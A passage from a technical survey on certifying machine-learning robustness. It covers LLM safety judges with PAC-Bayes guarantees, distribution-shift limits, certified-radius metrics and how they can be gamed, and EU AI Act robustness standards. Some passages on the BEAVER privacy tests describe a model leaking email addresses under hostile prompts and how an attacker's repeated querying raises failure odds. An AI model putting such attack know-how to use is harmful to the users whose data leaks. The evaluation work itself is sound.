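The problem is far worse for rare failures. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge's false alarm rate f is only 1%. The judge would flag 1% of a perfect model's answers and 1.0089% of the answers of a model at the limit. People would have to label about 3.4 million good answers to estimate f precisely enough to tell these two models apart, over 100 times as many as they would need to test the model without a judge.

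It takes less work to have people check only the flagged answers, about 300 out of 30,000. If none of them is a real failure, the rate of failures that the judge can catch is below 1 in 10,000. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the total failure rate is below about 1.1 in 10,000. But measuring the catch rate requires many real failures, which a model this reliable rarely produces.

In experiments on toxic comments and a chatbot's answers, Feng and colleagues kept the risk of passing a bad model near 5%. Prediction-powered inference, the technique mentioned earlier for monitoring, usually recognized good models more often. Feng and colleagues also warn that their formula relies on a normal approximation, which may lose precision when failures are rare.

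### A guarantee for the judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the judge's own error rate. They take a safety judge trained by others, adapt it to new labelled examples, and use the same examples to compute the guarantee.

Normally a model's error rate on its own training data guarantees nothing, because it may have memorized them. PAC-Bayes bounds allow for this by charging for the information that training has added. A simpler bound of the same kind shows the idea. If k bits are enough to describe everything that training changed, then training could have produced at most 2ᵏ different judges. With n examples, the following holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

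true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Lamb and colleagues adapted a judge with eight billion parameters by changing one number in each of its 32 layers. They rounded each number to two bits and stored one shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. The original parameters don't add to this total, because they were fixed before anyone drew the examples. At 95% confidence, the simple bound adds 19 percentage points for 792 examples and 1 point for 300,000. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, needed at least 800,000 bits. With that many bits, the bound would add 96 points even for 300,000 examples, which makes it vacuous.

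Lamb and colleagues used their tighter bound to certify five judges on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples. The guaranteed error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. The judges made 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more errors than judges fine-tuned with LoRA, which had no useful guarantee.

These limits are too high for certifying rare failures. A language model's true failure rate can exceed the share of flagged answers by as much as the judge's error rate. Even if the best of these judges flagged no answers, the model being tested might fail on up to 16.9% of prompts.

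### Prompts from another source

All the statistical guarantees above hold for the distribution the developer sampled. Lamb and colleagues state that theirs also assumes a fixed answering model, system prompt and decoding procedure (the rules for picking tokens from the model's probabilities). A change to any of these requires recomputing the guarantee.

In the driving tests, a certificate from clear weather would put Qwen2-VL's probability of recognizing a clear right turn at 78% or more, but in rain that probability is at most 10%. The decoding method can matter as much as the weather. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether Qwen3-4B kept email addresses private under hostile prompts. When they counted all possible answers, the upper limit on the probability of a private answer averaged 76%, so the model leaked addresses at least 24% of the time. When they sampled one answer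 per prompt with the model's default decoding, the interval for that probability was 94% to 99%.

Real users write prompts that templates don't cover. The email test in *BEAVER* draws from 10,000 prompts, but these are variations on 50 requests, and all the system prompts come from one basic script. A sample of 300 gives a precise result for that collection, but the result doesn't extend to other requests.

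An attacker who finds one prompt that makes the model fail can keep using it. Asking repeatedly also helps the attacker. BEAVER counts a prompt as safe if at most 10% of its answers are unacceptable, but at a 10% rate, an attacker who asks 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer.

An agent carries out long tasks by taking many actions in a row, so its inputs depend on what it has already done. It may open a web page that no tester anticipated, or act on its own earlier mistake. A new version of the model will take different actions and so receive different inputs, even if users ask for the same tasks. Small failure rates per step also add up over a long task. If each step fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, about 9.5% of 1,000-step tasks contain a failure. A developer can avoid assumptions about single steps by sampling whole tasks, but 30,000 one-hour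 tasks would take 30,000 hours of running time.

### Widening the guarantee

One remedy is to certify several distributions separately, such as questions about drugs, questions about symptoms and attempts at manipulation. If the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 on each, it is below 1 in 10,000 on every mixture of them, so the hospital doesn't need to know how often each kind occurs. To have 95% confidence that the results for 20 distributions all hold, each distribution needs about 60,000 prompts without a failure, or 1.2 million in total. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of questions that nobody included.

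A developer can also test the worst case for each sampled request by trying every wording on a fixed list and counting a failure if any wording fails. An attacker limited to that list cannot push the failure rate above the resulting bound. With 128 wordings, a sample of 30,000 requests takes 3.84 million runs. The model's answers have to be deterministic, or the test has to bound all the possible answers to each wording, as BEAVER does.

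The total variation bound covers unforeseen prompts, but even a small shift can add far more to the bound than a low certified failure rate. If 1% of a hospital's prompts are of a new kind and the rest follow the certified distribution, a guaranteed maximum failure rate of 0.01% rises to 1.01%. If the certified prompts all come from templates and real users never write exactly those texts, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Low rates are better preserved by a limit on how much more common any prompt can become. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the guaranteed maximum rises at most tenfold, to 0.1%. However, it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a limit for free text.

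A hospital that repeats the test on its own prompts doesn't have to measure the distance. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts an open model recompute its certificate for the prompts they will serve. BEAVER takes less than 25 minutes for 300 prompts, on one graphics processor for most of the models. Lamb and colleagues' method needs one pass over newly labelled data if the adapted judge stays the same. Each test needs fresh prompts that the developer has not used to fix failures, and the risk of issuing at least one wrong certificate grows with repeated tests, as the risk of a false alarm does in weekly monitoring.

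For agents, one can instead check each action before it takes effect, which doesn't depend on how common a prompt is. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only proposes actions, and a small program requires a machine-checked proof that each action meets written conditions. In a test with a simulated file system, the system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter inserted, below the target of 95%, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The system missed the other unsafe actions because the written conditions did not cover them.

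## Measures of robustness and the lack of a common one

If hospital B compares several classifiers, which one is most robust may depend on the measure. Even when the networks have the same kind of certificate, their ranking can change with the radius.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of radius

Let Rᵢ be the radius that a method can prove for a test image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ. Certified accuracy at radius ε is

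CA(ε) = share of test images with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and Rᵢ ≥ ε

Hu and colleagues give this figure at three ℓ2 radii for ten CIFAR-10 networks, all with a built-in limit on sensitivity. Four of them are:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
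| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The order at 108/255 is the reverse of the order at 36/255. Hu and colleagues point out that AOL's lead at the largest radius comes with much lower ordinary accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer LipNeXt for most purposes, but AOL is the better choice against an attacker who can make changes of 108/255. On CIFAR-100, the larger LipNeXt ranks first or ties for first at all three radii, so the reversal also depends on the dataset.

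Researchers have not settled on one radius. Work on Lipschitz networks usually reports 36/255, and work on randomized smoothing often reports 1.

Researchers have not settled on one distance for measuring robustness. For a photograph with 150,528 values, network A might have a proven ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and network B a proven ℓ2 radius of 1. A's certificate implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, and B's implies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026. Each network therefore looks far more robust than the other under the distance used to certify it. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this by using a distance other than the certified one.

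### Average certified radius

To avoid choosing a radius, many papers on randomized smoothing report the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero:

ACR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ, summed over the correctly classified images

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it gives weight to radii that a user may not care about. Up to a radius of 108/255, the larger LipNeXt has more area under its curve than AOL, but its curve is falling about twice as fast. If both curves kept falling at their last measured rate until they reached zero, the average certified radius would be about 0.48 for AOL and 0.36 for LipNeXt.

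*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of them, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its certified radius is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Misclassified images count as zero, so the average is about 0.38σ. Setting σ to 10 raises it to about 3.8.

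Progress on easy images also raises the average certified radius. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of an image's noisy copies that the network labels correctly. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 50% to 78% on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that training methods that improved the average made networks consistently less robust on hard images. They matched or beat the best published average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images from training, among other tricks.

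The number of noisy copies matters too, because it limits the radius that a unanimous vote can certify. Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of p over the test images instead. A reader can use it to work out the certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of copies, though only for the noise level that the developer used.

### Measures for altered and shifted data

Other measures summarize test results and prove nothing about untested inputs. Mean corruption error, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, uses 15 artificial corruptions of ImageNet photographs, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. For a corruption c, let E(s, c) be the network's error rate at strength s. The corruption error is

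CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_ref(s, c)

where both sums run over the five strengths and E_ref is the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the final score. A low mean can conceal a network that copes well with noise and fails in fog.

A relative version of corruption error replaces each error rate with its increase over the error rate on clean images, and the two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose the reference network is wrong on 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones. Network A's error rate rises from 20% to 50%, and network B's from 40% to 55%. A has the lower corruption error (63% against 69%), but B has the lower relative corruption error (38% against 75%), although it makes more mistakes than A on both clean and foggy images.

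Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of several named groups:

WGA = minimum over groups g of P(F(X) = Y | X belongs to g)

Suppose a speech recognizer is right on 95% of recordings of men and 85% of recordings of women. Its worst-group accuracy is 85%, and its overall accuracy cannot fall below that if only the mix of men and women changes. Accuracy could still be lower for a group that nobody has named. Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to chance when groups are small. With 20 groups of 100 recordings each and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 84%.

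Effective robustness separates robustness from general quality. Rohan Taori and colleagues defined it in their 2020 study of natural shifts, for which they tested 204 ImageNet models:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

The function β, a curve fitted to many existing models, predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary accuracy. Suppose models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted data, and models with 90% reach 81%. A classifier that scores 80% ordinarily and 72% on the shifted data then has an effective robustness of 4 points, and one that scores 90% and 81% has none. The second is still the better choice for a hospital facing that shift, because it is right more often.

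Some researchers measure robustness using signals inside the network. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) records which connections carry a large signal for each class and measures how much these patterns differ between classes. For the image classifier InceptionV3, the average difference was 0.365 on ImageNet photographs and 0.064 on drawings and other stylized images. For ResNet-50, it was 0.227 and 0.078, so InceptionV3 had the larger difference on photographs but the smaller one on stylized images. Khaitan and Banerjee offer the measure only as a diagnostic, and it does not translate into an error rate.

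### Does robustness to one shift predict robustness to another?

A common measure would be easier to justify if a model that handles one shift well usually handled others well too. There is some evidence that models behave this way. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found that across many models and datasets, accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with accuracy on unshifted data, once they had rescaled both. They called this "accuracy on the line". The pattern was much weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals.

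Where the pattern holds, ordinary accuracy may explain what looks like robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, found that larger models lost less accuracy. To see whether size itself was the reason, its designers computed a partial correlation, which removes the effect of a third variable:

r(1,2 | 3) = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

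They concluded that better ordinary accuracy explained the gains and that the number of parameters did not.

The same correction matters when comparing two shifts. Suppose accuracies on two shifted test sets correlate at 0.81 with each other, and each correlates at 0.9 with ordinary accuracy. The partial correlation is then zero, so once ordinary accuracy is known, accuracy on one shifted set doesn't help predict accuracy on the other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations for this reason when it compares shifted test sets for language models.

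Results for language models also vary with the task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives accuracy before and after two different changes to each of several tasks:

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag (judging prices) | 96% | 91% (new currency format) | 80% (typos) |
| IOI (working out who received something) | 98% | 83% (another language) | 71% (rephrasing) |
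| RAVEL (recalling facts) | 90% | 86% (another language) | 78% (different examples in the prompt) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 65% | 60% (new option symbols) | 55% (added distractor) |

Changing the language lowered performance by 15 points on one task and 4 on another. Anyone reporting a score for "robustness to language" would therefore need to name the task as well.

Difficult test data are not a substitute for shifted data. *OODBench* (2026) compared how vision-language models, which take both images and text, fail on shifted images and on difficult but ordinary photographs. Across 1,000 redraws of the set of difficult photographs, the pattern of failures always correlated at more than 0.9 with the original pattern. The pattern on shifted images correlated with that original pattern at −0.65.

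### When nobody knows what a model has seen

Measuring effective robustness requires an ordinary test set that resembles the training data. For a network trained only on ImageNet, held-out ImageNet photographs work. But many current models have trained on billions of images or much of the public web, and ImageNet may resemble their training data no more closely than the supposedly shifted data does. Models trained on image-caption pairs from the web had looked unusually robust when ImageNet was the only baseline. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues found that this advantage shrank when they also accounted for accuracy on other test sets.

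It can be hard to treat any public text as unseen by a language model. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service for language models, gives each model an "OOD Robustness Score" (OOD means out-of-distribution). The test uses 9,592 sentences, made by adding misspellings to sentences from a public collection of film reviews or rewriting them in other styles. A model may have seen the original reviews, the styles or both in training, in which case its score would partly reflect memory.

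One solution is to write new questions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 180 olympiad-level mathematics problems, half of them never published online. Mathematicians turned the solutions into short programs. For a geometry problem about a triangle, the program computes the right answer for any permitted side lengths, so the organizers can generate as many variants as they like. A model that has only memorized the published answer will fail on the variants. The organizers found variants that systematically misled models of the time, including GPT-5.2.

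Contestants must use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still answer a problem correctly after such changes. In early trials, a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time and a simple classifier using its activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Štefánik and colleagues limit the task to a fixed list of changes because they consider it intractable to determine robustness to all possible shifts.

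### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a wrong answer can also have a certified radius, even when an attack caused the error. Suppose an attacker alters an X-ray showing pneumonia by a distance of 1.5, which puts it 0.5 inside the region the network labels "no pneumonia". The altered image can then get a certificate with a radius of up to 0.5.

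If an attack changes the label and the altered image has a certified radius of R, the attack must have moved the image by more than R. So if the hospital can justify a limit ε on how far an attacker can move an image, a certified radius of at least ε on the image it receives proves that no attack has changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds under such a limit. They object that users may think it covers all attacks, and that it does not correct mistakes the network makes without an attack.

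Certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who sees the radius knows that no change within it will work and can start searching outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They argue that the only reliable information currently comes from a missing certificate, which marks an input that deserves more caution.

They also propose that papers compare methods by memory, computing time and how easily the work can run in parallel, since smoothing is easy to split among many processors but bound propagation may need more memory than one processor has. The annual verification competition already compares tools under equal conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Tests should also use data closer to real applications than the usual photograph collections.

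A radius also needs context, because, as Cullen and colleagues note, a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other images in one dataset and none in another. Developers could provide that context by also publishing the distance from each test image to the nearest one with a different label. For software, Cullen and colleagues suggest following OpenDP, an open project for data-privacy tools whose contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it.

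Certified accuracy partly answers the objection about wrong answers, since it counts only correct predictions. The classifier that always answers "cat" scores just 10%.

This resolves the question for comparing networks but not for individual patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, and the network certifies its answer on 700 of them and is right on 640 of those. Certified accuracy is 64%, but a doctor looking at a certified answer would be more interested to know that 91% of certified answers are correct. Developers could easily report both, but the 91% applies only to patients like those in the sample.

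Cullen and colleagues also address the objection that some protection is better than none. They argue that users who see a label such as "guaranteed" may neglect other safeguards, which could leave a system less secure overall.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The choice of measure will soon have legal consequences in Europe. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later training.

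Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the EU AI Act leaves robustness undefined because it gives no measures or acceptable limits. They say a usable definition has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes.

They illustrate this with two similar-looking studies that both used convolutional networks to detect disease in medical images and measured AUC before and after a change. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue images, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, and its developers tested it on American X-rays. Either network might pass its own test and fail the other's, and Article 15 does not specify which test a developer should use.

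Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new EU regulation postpones the deadline for meeting these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028. A pneumonia classifier would most likely belong to the second group, as part of a medical device. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment as largely cosmetic and says it only bought time.

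### Standards in progress

The Act leaves the technical details to harmonized standards. A developer who follows one can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed their deadline of April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and announced a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By July 2026, the two bodies had published a standard for quality management under the Act, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the standards for risk management,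 cybersecurity and data quality as in development.

The standard for robustness is further behind. Robustness was originally going to share Part 2 of the standard EN 18229 with accuracy, but accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. Part 2 now covers transparency, although its entry at DIN, the German standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness". DIN dates the start of work on Part 5 to 4 August 2026, so that part is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft of the part on logging, is already out for comment.

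The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 also covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview of methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include bound propagation. Part 3 will cover statistical methods. By June 2026, voting on its draft had closed, but ISO had not yet published it.

The draft of Part 3 that ISO (2025) circulated for comment describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No certificate could literally meet that definition, but the draft then narrows it. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, such as background noise for a system that transcribes German as spoken in Germany. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside that use, such as Austrian German or a different mix of male and female speakers.

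Under the draft, developers have to list the changes their system should withstand and test each one separately where possible, along with meaningful combinations. They choose the pass marks themselves and must justify them in writing. After deployment, they must regularly collect new data and repeat the tests against the same pass marks. They also have to consider the effects of moving a network to hardware with different arithmetic, the source of the false certificates that Murray found. The draft standardizes how developers assess robustness but does not produce a figure that buyers can compare across products.

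### One score, a profile, or measures for each use

A single score is the easiest to publish and to rank models by, but the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives each kind of shift. Suppose model A loses 5 points of accuracy on typos and 20 on rephrased questions, while model B loses 15 and 8. With equal weights, B looks slightly more robust, losing 11.5 points on average against A's 12.5. If typos make up 80% of the changes that a hospital's patients introduce and rephrasings make up the rest, weighting by those shares makes A look more robust, with a loss of 8 points against B's 13.6.

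Progress on one component can also set back another. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes seven dimensions of robustness, including resistance to attack, performance on new kinds of data and fairness under pressure. It cites evidence that training a model to be fairer can make it perform worse on unfamiliar data. A single score would hide this trade-off. It would also give developers a target to exploit, as happened with the average certified radius.

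A standard profile would report several measures side by side. For an image classifier, these might include ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy at several fixed radii, accuracy on named shifts, worst-group accuracy and the computation required. Such a profile can rule out poor choices, though it cannot always identify the best one. Among the ten CIFAR-10 networks that Hu and colleagues compare, six are each worse than some other network in both ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii. To choose among the remaining four, which are shown in the table above, a buyer has to decide which radius matters.

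Any standard profile also depends on maintained software. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, only five of which were active in January 2026. They estimate that half of such projects go six months without an update within about 3.4 years of starting. CleverHans, a well-known attack library with more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, was among the inactive ones. An old tool may still run, but it can make a network that resists only old attacks look more robust than it is.

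Tamponi and colleagues favour measures chosen for each application, within a layered system. General standards would set the vocabulary and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant changes and suitable tests. A public repository of methods and benchmarks would be easier to update than the standards. This approach partly matches the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which includes specifications for particular uses where relevant. But the Commission's research centre wants a few general requirements, with additions for individual sectors only when strictly necessary.

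Measures chosen for each use come closest to what a hospital needs to know, but a developer who chooses the tests can choose easy ones. For example, a developer could easily justify on paper a brightness range that the network already handles. The standard for a field should therefore set the tests, and preferably the minimum results, before developers submit their products.

The best arrangement is probably a short profile that every developer reports, combined with pass marks that depend on the use. For chest X-rays, the pass marks could cover missed pneumonias and false alarms at hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate results for each type of scanner and each main patient group. Certified accuracy at a stated radius would be needed only where someone might tamper with the images.
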